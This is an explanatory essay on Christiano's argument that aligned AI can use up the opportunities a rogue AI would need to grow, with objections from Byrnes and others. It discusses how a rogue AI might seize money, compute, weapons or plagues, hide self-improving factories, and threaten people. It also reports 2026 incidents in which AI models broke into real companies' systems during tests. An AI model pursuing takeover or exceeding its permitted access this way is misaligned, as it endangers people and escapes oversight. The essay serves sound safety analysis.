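# Paul Christiano's argument that aligned AI can consume the "free energy" a rogue AI needs

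## What Christiano wrote and where "free energy" comes from

AI safety researchers call an AI system aligned if it is trying to do what the people responsible for it want. They worry most about a rogue AI, an unaligned system that acts outside human control to gain power or resources. Even if some developers learn to build aligned systems, somebody less careful could still build a rogue AI. In 2022 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano argued that aligned systems would help even then, because they could take the easy opportunities first and leave a rogue AI with little to grow on. He called those opportunities "free energy", a metaphor from physics. The term covers untaken gains, such as money, computers or military advantage, that are open to anyone able to take them.

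Christiano made the remark in a dispute with Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the first people to write at length about the dangers of AI. In June 2022 Yudkowsky published "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities", which lists reasons to expect that artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most intellectual work) will kill everyone. He holds that survival requires a *pivotal act*, a large action, made possible by AI, that prevents anyone from later building an AI that destroys the world. On this view, a laboratory that aligns its own AI must also use it to stop others from building a dangerous one. One example, by Christiano's account, is restricting the availability of powerful computers.

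Christiano, who then ran a small non-profit called the Alignment Research Center, answered on 19 June 2022 with *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer*, a list of 19 agreements and 27 disagreements. He agrees with Yudkowsky that powerful AI has a good chance of permanently disempowering humanity, possibly in an abrupt coup. He also thinks AI will more likely take years than decades to go from having a large effect on the world to transforming it beyond recognition, with a real chance that it takes only months. Christiano therefore takes the danger seriously, but he wrote the list quickly. In a note before the disagreements, he warns that he has mostly stated them without argument, and the free-energy remark appears in number 5, which is three sentences long.

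In Disagreement 5, Christiano writes that the notion of a pivotal act "seems misguided". He argues that aligned AI systems can instead reduce the period of risk from an unaligned AI by advancing alignment research, convincingly demonstrating the danger, and "consuming the 'free energy' that an unaligned AI might have used to grow ...". He concludes that "no particular act needs to be pivotal" for the risk to fall greatly, and that the search for single pivotal acts produces unrealistic stories about the future and unrealistic pictures of what AI laboratories should do.

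Alignment research brings forward the day when people know how to build powerful AI safely, and a convincing demonstration gives companies and governments a reason to hold back in the meantime. Both work mainly by making it less likely that anyone builds a rogue AI. Consuming free energy changes the conditions a rogue AI would face once built, but does nothing to prevent its being built. It is therefore the only one of the three that still affects the outcome after the other two have failed. It also fits the phrase "period of risk" a little awkwardly, because it would make each year of the period less dangerous without obviously making the period shorter.

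In disagreement 6, Christiano explains why he wants an alternative. Many of the pivotal acts that Yudkowsky discusses require a laboratory to first gain a *decisive strategic advantage*, meaning enough power for one actor to override all others, and then use it to enforce a fairly limited policy, such as the restriction on computers. Christiano objects that a laboratory with that much power could also dictate a new world order, so existing states would be right to see it as a threat to their existence. He thinks Yudkowsky greatly underestimates how hard a covert takeover would be for an AI developer, how forcefully governments would respond to the possibility, and "how toxic this kind of plan is". He admits that ordinary policy influence would need unusual success by historical standards, but he puts its chances well above the chances of survival that Yudkowsky gives. He argues that preferring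 the takeover route therefore requires extreme confidence about how governments work, and he doubts that Yudkowsky has the knowledge to support it.

If that is right, a world in which many different actors use aligned systems for useful, ordinary work has a political advantage over one that waits for a single laboratory to take decisive action, because nobody has to seize anything. Whether this work adds up to enough protection is a separate question, which disagreement 6 does not help answer.

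### The metaphor

In physics, free energy is the part of a system's energy that can do work. For a system with internal energy U and entropy S (roughly, how far the energy has spread out), in surroundings at temperature T, it is F = U − TS, and the most work the system can do equals the amount by which F falls. A tank of hot water on a cold day can drive an engine until the water is as cold as the air. The water still holds a great deal of energy after that, but no engine can run on it. In the economic analogy, a world without free energy may still be enormously rich, but somebody already holds all the resources that were available to take.

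Yudkowsky had borrowed the term five years earlier. In Christiano's post, "free energy" links to "An Equilibrium of No Free Energy", a chapter of Yudkowsky's 2017 book *Inadequate Equilibria*, which is about when a person can expect to do better than the society around them. So Christiano was answering Yudkowsky with one of Yudkowsky's own ideas, and the chapter is the best guide to the clause in disagreement 5. It distinguishes three properties that people tend to confuse.

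A market is *efficient*, relative to you, if you cannot predict the average change in its prices. You may still expect prices to move. Suppose you think a share has a 30% chance of rising by $10, a 20% chance of falling by $15, and a 50% chance of staying the same. The expected change is 0.3 × 10 − 0.2 × 15 = 0, so you can't expect to profit by buying the share or betting against it.

A market is *inexploitable* if you cannot profit from its mistakes, even where you can see them. Yudkowsky's example is a town called Boomville with 10,000 houses for sale. Twenty thousand fools believe that prices can only rise, and 10,000 fund managers expect a collapse. The fools bid against one another until half of them give up, which leaves prices far too high. If the managers were trading shares, they could borrow some, sell them, and buy them back after the fall, and their selling would push the price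 down at once. Nobody can do that with a particular house, so the managers can only stay away. They could profit from an underpriced house by buying it, but Boomville's overpriced houses offer an outsider no free energy.

*Adequacy* concerns whether a system does the good that it could cheaply do. Yudkowsky imagines a field in which academics want citations and grantmakers want prestige. A project that would buy a hundred years of healthy life per dollar, but would bring neither citations nor prestige, goes undone. Adding an altruistic researcher doesn't fix this, because no funder will pay for the work, and adding an altruistic funder doesn't either, because no qualified researcher will take the money. Everyone in the field competes fiercely for grants and journal space, so no easy gains are left, yet the field is failing badly at what outsiders suppose is its purpose.

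A whole world can likewise use up its free energy without being wise, just or well governed. Bad government also doesn't show that an ambitious newcomer could take over. Yudkowsky calls that inference the Free Energy Fallacy. In his example, a novice sees that an institution meant to cook omelettes makes terrible ones, and concludes that a better cook could take it over. But the people inside are competing as hard as they can for something other than good omelettes, and the better cook would have to beat them at that. Human folly alone is therefore weak evidence that a rogue AI would find the world easy to exploit.

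The chapter also contains the reason the argument needs aligned *AI* and cannot rely on existing human competition. Whether a market is efficient depends on the intelligence of whoever is trying to beat it. Yudkowsky grants that a superintelligence might well predict price movements that no human fund manager could. In his fuller definition, a system tends to be inexploitable for some resource when many agents are really trying to get that resource and have strategies at least as good as the best ones open to you. If "you" are a rogue AI, present-day markets fail this test as soon as you can find better strategies than human traders can. They might pass it again if the traders had AI systems of similar ability working for them.

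### A weaker and a stronger claim

In disagreement 5, Christiano claims that aligned systems *can* consume free energy, which would be true even if nobody used them that way. Two days later, in a comment of 21 June 2022, he went further and predicted that we will "probably" stay near an equilibrium in which no free energy remains for powerful AI to harvest. Whether that prediction comes true depends on how companies, armies and governments behave.

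People who retell the argument often say that the opportunities will already be gone by the time a rogue AI appears. Christiano makes that forecast in the comment, qualified with "probably", but in the post he claims only that aligned systems could take the opportunities. The claim about ability is at most a reason to act, for example by putting aligned systems to work quickly and broadly, whereas the forecast offers some reassurance about what will happen anyway. Showing that governments will be slow to adopt AI would weaken the forecast but not the claim about ability. To weaken both, an objector would have to show that aligned systems could not take the relevant opportunities, for instance because taking them would mean doing something that no aligned system would do.

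Christiano's other views fit the weaker claim better. In his list of agreements, he writes that even a world which recognised the risk might respond in a totally unproductive way. In 2019 he put the odds of humanity rising to such a challenge at 50%, and COVID lowered his confidence. A forecast that the world will nonetheless leave no free energy for a rogue AI must therefore rest on something other than collective good sense. Self-interest is the natural candidate, since the hungry organisms in Yudkowsky's chapter eat up the free energy by each feeding for itself, and they need no common plan. This would also fit Christiano's remark, in disagreement 26, that he does not think surviving worlds have a plan in the sense Yudkowsky is looking for.

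### Four premises

Christiano never set the argument out in steps. The following reconstruction, whose wording and division into premises are not his, lists what has to be true for the stronger claim to hold and for it to matter:

1. By the time a rogue AI acts, aligned systems about as capable as the rogue exist.
2. People have deployed those systems widely enough to take the opportunities.
3. What the systems take includes what a rogue would need.
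4. Without those opportunities, the rogue cannot far outgrow the rest of the world.

The weaker claim needs less. It can do without premise 2 as a prediction, so long as wide deployment is possible.

*Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* is the most useful source on premise 1. Christiano expects AI systems to get better at improving themselves gradually, with no crucial threshold, so that any system able to overpower humanity will have had slightly less impressive predecessors. (How gradually is the subject of a long-running dispute about fast and slow "takeoff".) The premise also requires those predecessors to be aligned, and Christiano acknowledges that they may not be. By the time an AI could defeat humanity with molecular nanotechnology, he writes, earlier systems will either have radically advanced human research or will "kill humans in more boring ways". A reader similarly argued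 in the comments that Yudkowsky's stories should concern the first AI able to attempt a takeover, so either that AI is weaker than the stories suppose, or people have already built aligned systems nearly up to its level. Without predecessors that are both similarly capable and aligned, the premise fails, and Christiano agrees that if incredibly powerful unaligned systems were running on a server farm somewhere, humanity would have very little chance of keeping meaningful control of its future.

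The post gives no argument for premise 2. Premise 3 is easy to overlook because "free energy" sounds like a single substance. But a system is only ever inexploitable with respect to a particular resource, as an example from Yudkowsky's chapter illustrates. Yudkowsky's wife had a winter depression that the standard treatment, half an hour a day in front of a bright lamp, did not cure. After finding no sign that any researcher had tried it, he strung some 130 bright bulbs around their apartment, and her depression mostly lifted. He did not expect this to make him rich or famous, because many capable people compete for money and fame. But hardly anyone was competing to invent unusual light treatments, so he could still find one that worked. An economy full of aligned AI could likewise compete away every easy profit and still leave something that only a rogue AI would want.

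Premise 4 depends on the word "explosively". A rogue AI that begins with a thousandth of the world's resources will keep that share indefinitely if its holdings grow at the same rate as everyone else's. To reach half, it must double about ten times relative to the rest of the world, which takes a decade at one relative doubling a year and ten weeks at one a week. Christiano thinks the faster kind of relative growth has to come from opportunities that others have missed. He does not say why a rogue could not instead take what others already hold by force or fraud. A rogue that never grew large might also still do terrible damage with its thousandth.

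## How aligned AI would use up a rogue AI's opportunities

In a comment under his post, Christiano wrote that consuming free energy means things like taking the jobs that unaligned AI could have done, making computers really hard to hack into, and improving military and police technology so that a misaligned AI has no significant advantage. He also imagines AI systems doing alignment research and helping people negotiate and enforce agreements about destructive technologies, but lists these separately from consuming free energy.

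The examples cover money, computers and force, and they stretch the "free energy" metaphor a little. A badly secured computer already belongs to somebody, so only the chance to steal it is free. Stretching the metaphor this way helps the argument, because the post leaves open why a rogue AI could not take what others hold. In the comment, Christiano answers that aligned systems would make theft and conquest harder too. The systems protect people only if people put them to work, which is premise 2, and by late 2026 they had done so very unevenly.

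### Jobs

A rogue AI would begin without a legal name or a bank account, but it could sell work online through an accomplice or a front company. Suppose one copy costs $2 an hour to run and does programming that customers usually pay a person $50 an hour to do. Each hour of work makes a $48 profit, enough to run another 24 copies for an hour, and those copies can look for customers too.

Now suppose that anyone can buy aligned systems that are as capable as the rogue and cost about the same. Programming firms use them and undercut one another, and the price of an hour's work falls toward $2. The rogue can still find customers, but it earns about what it spends on computers, so it has almost nothing left to grow with. This works even if aligned systems don't do every job, as long as some suppliers in each line of work use them and compete on price.

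A rogue AI keeps its profit margin in any market where prices have not fallen. This might be a trade where hardly anyone uses AI yet, or one where customers insist on a human professional and the rogue AI can pass for one. It can also still make money from fraud and extortion, since no aligned system will compete with it there.

A quarter of American businesses use AI, as do more than 60% of computing and publishing firms, according to Census Bureau figures reported in Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (December 2026). In Gallup's *How AI Is Changing the Way Employees Spend Time at Work* (November 2026), 53% of American employees said in the third quarter of 2026 that they used AI at work at least a few times a year, and 16% said they used it daily.

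The pattern across industries mildly supports Christiano's argument, because a rogue AI working over the internet would probably look for its first customers in software and text. But both surveys measure whether people use AI at all, while the argument depends on prices having fallen close to the cost of running it. An employee who consults a chatbot a few times a year leaves nearly all of the opportunity available to a rogue AI, so the figures are compatible with large profit margins across most of the economy.

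Self-interest at least encourages firms to use up these opportunities, because a firm that replaces $50 of labour with $2 of computing keeps the difference until its competitors catch up. Computer security doesn't offer the same incentive.

### Computers

A rogue AI that breaks into a computer can run copies of itself there without paying, and the copies can search for ways into more computers. Aligned AI can search the same software for flaws first, but finding a flaw doesn't fix it. Somebody has to confirm that the flaw is real, tell the people who maintain the software, write a repair (a "patch"), and get the owners of the affected machines to install it. Until an owner installs the patch, anyone else who finds the flaw can use it to break into that machine. Publishing a patch can even help attackers for a while, since they can study it to learn what is wrong with the machines that don't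 have it yet.

Project Glasswing, which the AI company Anthropic began in April 2026, is the best-documented attempt to get ahead of attackers, and it comes very close to carrying out Christiano's proposal on a large scale. Anthropic gave about 50 organizations that build or maintain important software early access to Claude Mythos Preview, a model it had withheld from the public because it did not have strong enough safeguards against misuse. In June, Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026) announced places for about 150 more organizations. According to Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026), the early access gave defenders time to find and fix flaws before models of similar ability became generally available.

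In about a month, Anthropic and its partners found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, according to Anthropic's May update, *Project Glasswing* (2026). The internet infrastructure company Cloudflare alone found 2,000 flaws, 400 of them high or critical. By the end of July, the total had reached at least 129,000 verified flaws of all severities, according to The Hacker News' *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (2026). Anthropic thinks this is an undercount because it surveyed only some of the partners.

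How quickly flaws were fixed depended heavily on who had to fix them. Mozilla found and fixed 271 flaws in version 150 of its Firefox browser, more than ten times as many as it had found in version 148 with an older Claude model. Companies that used a related Anthropic product on their own code patched over 2,100 flaws in three weeks. Patching was much slower for open-source software, which anyone may use and volunteers often maintain. By late May, Anthropic had reported 530 high- or critical-severity flaws to open-source maintainers, who had patched 75. Several maintainers said they were badly short of time, and some asked Anthropic to send its reports more slowly.

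Anthropic expected many more patches soon, because maintainers conventionally get 90 days before a flaw becomes public, but few followed. In November, the security company VulnCheck reviewed Anthropic's public ledger of open-source findings. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counts 37,966 findings, of which Anthropic had marked 217 as fixed. Since September, the ledger had gained nearly 12,000 findings and 15 fixes.

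The 217 repairs amount to 0.6% of the 37,966 findings, but that figure makes the position look worse than it is. Most of the findings are the model's own reports, which no person has yet confirmed, and some are wrong. The maintainers of curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, rejected 19 of the 34 published reports about their software. In September, by VulnCheck's count, fewer than a tenth of the findings had reached a maintainer. It is fairer to compare the repairs with the roughly 5,500 open-source flaws that Anthropic had verified by October, which puts the figure at about 4%. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, adds that outsiders can measure only the open-source part of the project, because companies such as Microsoft and Cisco quietly patch their own products and those repairs are not recorded in the ledger.

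The largest number, the partners' 129,000 flaws, has no matching public count of repairs. Early on, the security writer Bruce Schneier observed in *Anthropic's Project Glasswing Update* (2026) that almost none of the reported flaws had been patched. He thought something was "fishy" about the data and objected that Anthropic was asking for trust while withholding the details.

Even on a generous reading, Anthropic and its partners found opportunities much faster than anyone closed them, at least in open-source software. Anthropic says the limit used to be how quickly people could find flaws, and is now how quickly they can verify, disclose and patch them. To remove that limit, more capable aligned AI would have to write and test patches as well as find flaws, and The Hacker News warns that patches written by AI can introduce new flaws. Somebody would also have to install the patches. This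 resembles the failures of adequacy in Yudkowsky's chapter, because the volunteer who makes the repair gets very little of the benefit, which goes to the millions of strangers who use the software.

VulnCheck also reports that attackers have exploited only two of the 442 publicly catalogued flaws that it credits to Anthropic. This is less reassuring about a rogue AI than about human criminals, who have limited time and go after what pays best. A rogue AI could set thousands of copies to work on flaws that no person would consider worth the time.

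Wide deployment also carries a risk in this field that it doesn't carry in accountancy or translation. A model that can find flaws for defenders can also find them for attackers, so the companies with the best models hesitate to release them widely. The Claude models on general sale block most cybersecurity work, according to Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026), and professionals must apply for versions with fewer restrictions. The Next Web reported that OpenAI restricted GPT-5.5-Cyber in the same way, and added that limiting access to trusted partners will stop working once models of this ability are common. Schneier doubts that early access to Mythos gave partners much of a lead, because he rejects the claim that it is better than other models at finding flaws. If he is right, lacking early access put both other organizations and attackers at less of a disadvantage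 than Anthropic supposed.

### Breaking in first

Christiano allows that defenders may never catch up with the repairs. In what he calls the worst case, many computers stay vulnerable, but an aligned AI compromises them before a rogue AI can. The aligned AI would then have to fix each flaw itself or stay on each machine and keep others out. This would get around the shortage of maintainers, because breaking in requires no help from whoever wrote the software or owns the computer.

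He does not say who would authorize it. If the owner agrees, the aligned AI is providing an ordinary security service. Without the owner's agreement, breaking in is a crime in most countries, whatever the motive. A government could permit it, and there is a small precedent. In April 2021 the US Justice Department announced that the FBI, with a court's approval, had removed attackers' tools from hundreds of privately owned mail servers without asking the owners. But the FBI did not repair the flaws that had let the attackers in, and it dealt only with computers in the United States. A rogue AI could use computers anywhere, and to deny it all of them, many governments would have to give similar permission. Otherwise somebody would have to break into computers in countries that had refused, and those countries would probably regard that as an attack.

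The idea is also hard to reconcile with Christiano's own objection to pivotal acts. Whoever directed an AI that occupied every weakly defended computer would have something close to a decisive strategic advantage. Christiano may have in mind many aligned systems working for different people, which would spread the power. But then owners who discovered an intruder, and defenders who encountered another defender's AI, would need a way to tell a friendly system from a rogue one.

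Events in 2026 suggest that this would be hard even for the developers. Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents in which Claude models broke into real systems during cybersecurity tests. The testers had told the models that the environment was simulated, but a configuration mistake had connected them to the internet. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026), Anthropic judged the behaviour misaligned because the models discounted evidence that their surroundings were real and pursued their tasks recklessly. It found no attempt at concealment in these cases. Meta and Google confirmed that their models had also entered real companies' systems during tests (CNN, *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing*, August 2026; The Indian Express, *Gemini hacked three companies in first known breakout by Google's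 AI*, September 2026).

In the four Claude incidents, the models were working on tasks that people had set them, so these are not examples of a rogue AI gathering resources. They do show that some real systems were still open to models of this ability in the summer of 2026, several months after defenders had got early access to such a model. One of the models involved was Claude Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview that Anthropic supplies to defenders. Christiano divides AI systems into aligned ones that close opportunities and unaligned ones that exploit them, but Mythos 5 did useful defensive work for some organizations and broke into the systems of others. A model that can mistake a real company for a practice target is a poor candidate for general permission to break into vulnerable machines.

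### Armies and police

A rogue AI that could neither earn nor steal enough might turn to force. It could use weapons, or people willing to act for it, to seize a data centre or to stop anyone from switching it off. The danger is greatest if it can invent something its opponents cannot counter. Christiano proposes that aligned AI make similar inventions first, for armies and police. If the rogue AI designs a better drone, the army should already have one about as good and a way to shoot drones down.

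A rogue AI with the same technology as a state would still be well behind, because states start with the factories, the bases and the trained people. The army's AI can therefore be somewhat worse than the rogue, as long as the rogue's inventions can't make up for everything else it lacks. Police could similarly use aligned AI to trace payments and find human accomplices. But some weapons would still be much easier to use than to stop, and having the same weapons gives little protection against them.

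There is little public evidence that any of this has made the world safer from a rogue AI. Armed forces use AI against other states, but their skill at locating an enemy's tanks is a poor measure of how ready they are for an opponent with no territory. For police work, the nearest evidence is a case in Anthropic's account of Project Glasswing. At one partner bank, Mythos Preview helped detect and stop a fraudulent $1.5 million transfer after a criminal got into a customer's email account and made fake phone calls. The case is relevant because a rogue AI might well try the same kind of fraud, but it is one anecdote from the company that makes the model.

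Self-interest also won't lead armies to the right defences as directly as it leads firms to cheap labour. A firm that is slow to adopt AI loses customers, but an army may not learn that it has fallen behind until it has to fight. Rivalry gives states a strong motive to build better weapons against each other, but a much weaker one to secure those weapons against a rogue AI, which none of them has yet faced. An army that deploys AI-controlled drones with unpatched software flaws gives a rogue AI more weapons it could steal.

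## Opportunities that aligned AI might leave open

Jobs, computers and weapons are things people already want to use or protect, so somebody has a reason to apply aligned AI to them, but a rogue AI might grow by some other route. Premise 3 is that the resources and opportunities aligned systems take include those a rogue AI would need. Christiano made a general argument for a very similar claim three years before he wrote about free energy.

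### Copying the rogue's strategy

In *The strategy-stealing assumption* (2019), Christiano assumes that whatever strategy an unaligned AI could use to gain influence over the long-run future, a group of people with similar resources could use a similar one. The name comes from a game theory argument that the second player in tic-tac-toe can't have a winning strategy. If there were one, the first player could mark any square and then follow that strategy as if playing second. An extra mark never hurts, so both players would be able to force a win, which is impossible.

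Christiano applies the idea to a world where an unaligned AI controls 1% of the resources and people control the rest. The people could divide into 99 groups, each with as much as the AI. If every group has aligned AI and copies the unaligned AI's strategy, each should do about as well as the unaligned AI, so people should expect to keep about 99% of the influence. They might do better by joining forces against it. Christiano wants people's influence to be flexible, meaning they can decide later what to use it for, because they don't yet know what they want in the long run.

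Unlike the two players in tic-tac-toe, people and a rogue AI may not have the same moves available or want the same thing. Much of the essay lists ways the assumption could fail. Alignment might be so hard that people's AI is less capable than the rogue AI. People are also easier to kill than software and easier to persuade, which matters if their AI does whatever they want. A rogue AI that doesn't mind a ruinous war can extract concessions from people who do, and it can take gambles with the whole world that they would refuse. Some people may care little about the distant future and never compete for it. In the comments, Christiano added that others might hand their resources to an unaligned AI because they thought it was a good idea at the time.

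Christiano treats the cases where the assumption fails as exceptions, and still thinks it is a useful approximation if people can solve alignment. Steven Byrnes, who researches the safety of brain-like AI, drew the opposite conclusion because he expects a rogue AI to pick whichever exception suits it best. He made this argument in a comment on disagreement 5, with examples of free energy that aligned AI would leave alone.

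### What people would not let aligned AI do

In some of Byrnes's examples, people might not trust a supposedly aligned AI enough to let it secure their nuclear weapons systems, hack into an enemy's, repeatedly improve its own design, or launch self-replicating spacecraft that nobody could call back. A rogue AI would presumably be willing to do all of these.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer who has long written about AI safety, had raised a related problem in a comment on the 2019 essay. An AI that defers to its user will respect the user's mistakes, and a person can't steal a strategy that is too subtle for them to understand. Christiano replied that he had in mind broader instructions than starting a car company. The user could ask the AI to make money and keep it under the user's control, and the AI would know which resources were worth having because it had learned from an even more capable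 AI. This deals with the user's ignorance only if the user lets the AI act for reasons the user can't follow, which most people would refuse to do in the cases Byrnes describes.

People can sometimes get much of the benefit without trusting an AI that much. For example, an AI could look for flaws in a copy of the weapons software and leave the repairs to engineers. Caution is a bigger disadvantage in self-improvement. Suppose each round of improvement takes a week and makes an AI 10% better. In 12 weeks, a rogue AI that skips every safety check completes 12 rounds and becomes about 3.1 times as good. A developer that spends three extra weeks checking each round completes three, and its AI becomes about 1.3 times as good. A developer that started far enough ahead may stay in front for a while, but its lead shrinks because of the checks.

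Distrust of AI is a good objection to the forecast that little free energy will remain, but it doesn't refute the weaker claim that aligned systems *could* consume it. That claim is of little use to a general who can't tell whether an AI is aligned, and after the break-ins of summer 2026 a general would be right to hesitate. Better ways of checking alignment would let people use AI for more of these jobs, so two of the remedies in disagreement 5, alignment research and consuming free energy, depend on each other here.

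In other cases people might trust the AI and still reject the defence it proposes. Byrnes imagines a case where the only workable defence against "gray goo", hypothetical microscopic machines that endlessly copy themselves, is another kind of tiny machine that spreads through the natural world, harming wildlife and crossing national borders. He doubts people would release it. Other defences might require an implausible number of people to agree, or large immediate sacrifices for uncertain benefits. He also finds it hard to imagine people using, or even looking for, a way to melt every advanced computer chip that isn't on an approved list.

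Political limits can shift quickly in an emergency, but the defensive machines would have to be in place before the attack. In early 2020, after people had begun to die, governments closed schools and borders within weeks, which few would have thought possible the year before. Refusing to deploy the machines might also be the right decision, since a machine designed to spread everywhere could do great harm by mistake.

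These refusals, too, mainly weaken the forecast. An aligned AI could build the defence if the right people asked it to, but it wouldn't do so unasked. Where no government would ever give permission, the AI would never use that ability.

### Harms that nobody wants to cause

Byrnes's remaining example is an AI that removes all the oxygen from the atmosphere. Aligned AI can take a job before a rogue AI gets it, but it can't take this opportunity first without causing the same harm. It can only try to prevent the attack, which is a different task from carrying it out. The attack-defense balance is how hard it is to cause a given harm compared with preventing it. Byrnes says destroying a power grid may be much easier or much harder than protecting one, and he doesn't claim to know the balance in any particular field.

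A rogue AI is unlikely to start by removing the oxygen from the atmosphere, which contains about a million billion tonnes of it. An engineered plague is a more practical example of the same problem, because defenders can't protect a city from a plague by releasing it first. They need detectors, masks, vaccines and a way of getting them to people in time. Even if their AI has the same knowledge of biology as the rogue AI, the disease may spread faster than factories can make the vaccine.

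Where this is so, the objection defeats the weaker claim as well as the stronger one. Aligned systems don't have to be more capable than a rogue AI to take a job or fix a security flaw first. But to protect against a plague, they need a defence that works, and equal ability doesn't guarantee one.

Such cases matter to Christiano's argument even though he was writing about an AI that uses free energy to *grow*. A plague would bring a rogue AI no money or computers, but it could kill everybody who stands in its way. This would help only a rogue AI that could run power stations and chip factories without people, which early ones probably could not do. One that still needed people could threaten them with a plague instead, which is the bargaining advantage Christiano listed in 2019.

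Another commenter, replying to Christiano's examples of jobs, computers and weapons, was enthusiastic about making civilization more secure for the reasons he gave. But they worried that defenders must do a lot of work for each increase in protection, because an intelligent adversary attacks the weakest link rather than a random one.

Suppose there are 20 separate ways to cause a catastrophe, and defenders have a 95% chance of having closed each one. If these chances are independent, the probability that all 20 are closed is 0.95^20, or about 36%. To raise it to 95%, the defenders would need about a 99.7% chance in every area, which means cutting the chance of a gap in each to roughly a twentieth of what it was. The defenders' odds of avoiding a catastrophe are somewhat better than this, because the rogue AI still has to find a gap and be able to use it. Byrnes also worries that the rogue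 AI needs only one bad imbalance and can choose which.

Rivalry between states won't necessarily remove these opportunities either. The commenter expects spying between great powers to make security much better than it would otherwise be. But none of those powers wants to release a plague that kills all humans, so their rivalry may not produce good defences against one. Governments have other reasons to prepare for plagues, such as natural epidemics and terrorism, but those preparations would help less if a rogue AI designed its plague to differ from ordinary ones, as it would have strong reason to do.

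The commenter also suspects that a sophisticated economy is more fragile than a simple one, because much of its sophistication serves to improve returns in peacetime. A hospital that keeps three months of supplies is paying for storage it seldom needs. An AI hired to cut costs might reduce the stock to three days and rely on fast deliveries, which works well unless somebody attacks the delivery network. In this case, competition for easy profits also uses up the reserves people would need to survive an attack. Christiano could reply that aligned AI might plan for disruption as well, but somebody would have to pay for the spare capacity, and competitors without it could charge less.

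### Whether the defence would itself be a pivotal act

The commenter owngrove agrees with Byrnes and adds that where taking some free energy means breaking with law or accepted politics, the only way to take it may look a lot like a pivotal act. Where there is no acceptable way to take it, owngrove argues, the only option is to prevent any equally capable unaligned AI from existing. Owngrove allows that this need not involve a pivotal act, though Yudkowsky argues that nothing else is practical. Owngrove concludes that whether such opportunities exist is a key point of dispute, "plausibly the main one", between people who favour pivotal acts and people who favour gradual risk reduction.

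Byrnes's example of melting chips supports this reading, because Yudkowsky's usual example of a pivotal act is destroying the world's advanced chips. The defensive machines fit less well, because they would protect people from one weapon without stopping anyone from building another rogue AI. However drastic they were, they would not be a pivotal act by Yudkowsky's definition. There are also many options between a laboratory acting alone and business as usual. Governments could openly agree on a drastic measure, whereas Christiano's complaint in disagreement 6 was about a laboratory seizing the power to impose one.

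In October 2022, Byrnes returned to the subject in *What does it take to defend the world against out-of-control AGIs?* He still doubts that careful people with aligned AI could protect the world from a dangerous system built by somebody careless, unless they were willing to take steps far outside what is now politically acceptable.

*If we solve alignment, do we die anyway?* reaches a similar conclusion by a different argument. It describes a scenario in which people solve alignment, nobody carries out a pivotal act, and more and more people come to own AI capable of improving itself. Sooner or later, somebody tells theirs to hide, improve itself and take over. Better network security doesn't help much, because the AI can leave the network, build self-replicating factories, underground if necessary, and stay there until it has invented a weapon that works. This AI is aligned with its owner,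 so it isn't rogue in the usual sense, but the scenario is still a problem for Christiano. It shows that "aligned" AI consumes free energy on behalf of whoever owns it, including people who want to rule everyone else.

Rivals might still detect the hidden factory. It needs land, power, raw materials and machines, and other people's AI could watch for unusual purchases or electricity use. In an earlier post, from January 2022, Byrnes listed advantages of out-of-control AI, such as being able to steal, lie and start pandemics, and not having to coordinate many people. Max Ra asked in the comments whether such an AI would really come out ahead overall. He expected the human world to be very hostile to any AI that was not verified to be good, or that turned out to lie, cheat or steal. A rogue AI that nobody will sell to or work with has to do everything by stealth, which is slow, but people can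 shut it out this way only if they can identify it.

These replies came from Byrnes and other readers, not Yudkowsky. Yudkowsky commented under Christiano's post on other matters but seems not to have answered the free-energy remark directly. His belief that a pivotal act is necessary implies that he would reject consuming free energy as a substitute for one, but it is unclear which of these objections, if any, he would have used.

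### Agreements and partial protection

The AI-assisted agreements on destructive technologies that Christiano mentions in his comment are a partial answer to cases where defence is hopeless. They would cover powerful AI itself, and would limit access to these technologies or manage the consequences. A rogue AI's suppliers could sign such an agreement even though the AI would not. If every company that makes DNA to order screened its customers, an AI planning a plague would have to fool one of them or build its own equipment. Aligned AI could check the orders and look for firms that were cheating.

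Agreements work best when an attacker needs something rare that few people make. They do much less against an attack that uses common materials, and they require the wide cooperation that Byrnes doubts people can achieve. An agreement to limit powerful AI or the computers that run it would cover the most dangers, and it is close to the policy that Christiano says a pivotal act would enforce. He and Yudkowsky may disagree less about this goal than about who should achieve it.

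Yudkowsky had already explained why he doubted the cooperative route in *Discussion with Eliezer Yudkowsky on AGI interventions* (2021). He says that at least some leaders of the top AI companies would rather coordinate than destroy the world, but he is pessimistic about what happens once the technology has spread further. He also repeats the researcher Andrew Critch's reminder that such pessimism can be self-fulfilling, because people who think coordination is impossible won't try it. If Yudkowsky is right about timing, AI may become good enough to help negotiate a treaty at about the time when too many people would have to sign it.

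Christiano can also point out that he promised only a large reduction in risk. A defence may stop the rogue AIs that actually appear even if it would fail against the strongest possible one. *AI offense defense balance in a multipolar world* gives several reasons to expect early, fairly weak rogue AIs. An AI that expects its developer to shut it down may prefer a poor chance of winning to certain defeat, and others may act too soon because they are overconfident or misunderstand their situation. The essay quotes the philosopher Toby Ord, who makes a similar point about models that know their developers will replace them within months.

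Closing some routes is worthwhile against opponents like these even if others stay open, because a weak rogue AI may not be able to use the ones that remain. The benefit disappears if one open route is so easy that any rogue AI can take it, and it shrinks as the number of attempts grows. If each rogue AI has a 10% chance of succeeding, the world has about a 35% chance of surviving ten of them. Halving each one's chance to 5% raises that to about 60%, but even at 5%, the chance of surviving 50 attempts is only 8%.

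## Why the speed of takeoff matters to the argument

The first rogue AIs will be weak only if AI improves slowly enough for weak ones to appear before strong ones. People also need time to build and deploy aligned systems. *Takeoff* is the period in which AI goes from having a large effect on the world to transforming it, and researchers call it slow or fast depending on how long and smooth it is. A slow takeoff makes it easier to believe premise 1, that aligned systems about as capable as the rogue will exist when it acts, and premise 4, that a rogue without easy opportunities can't far outgrow everyone else.

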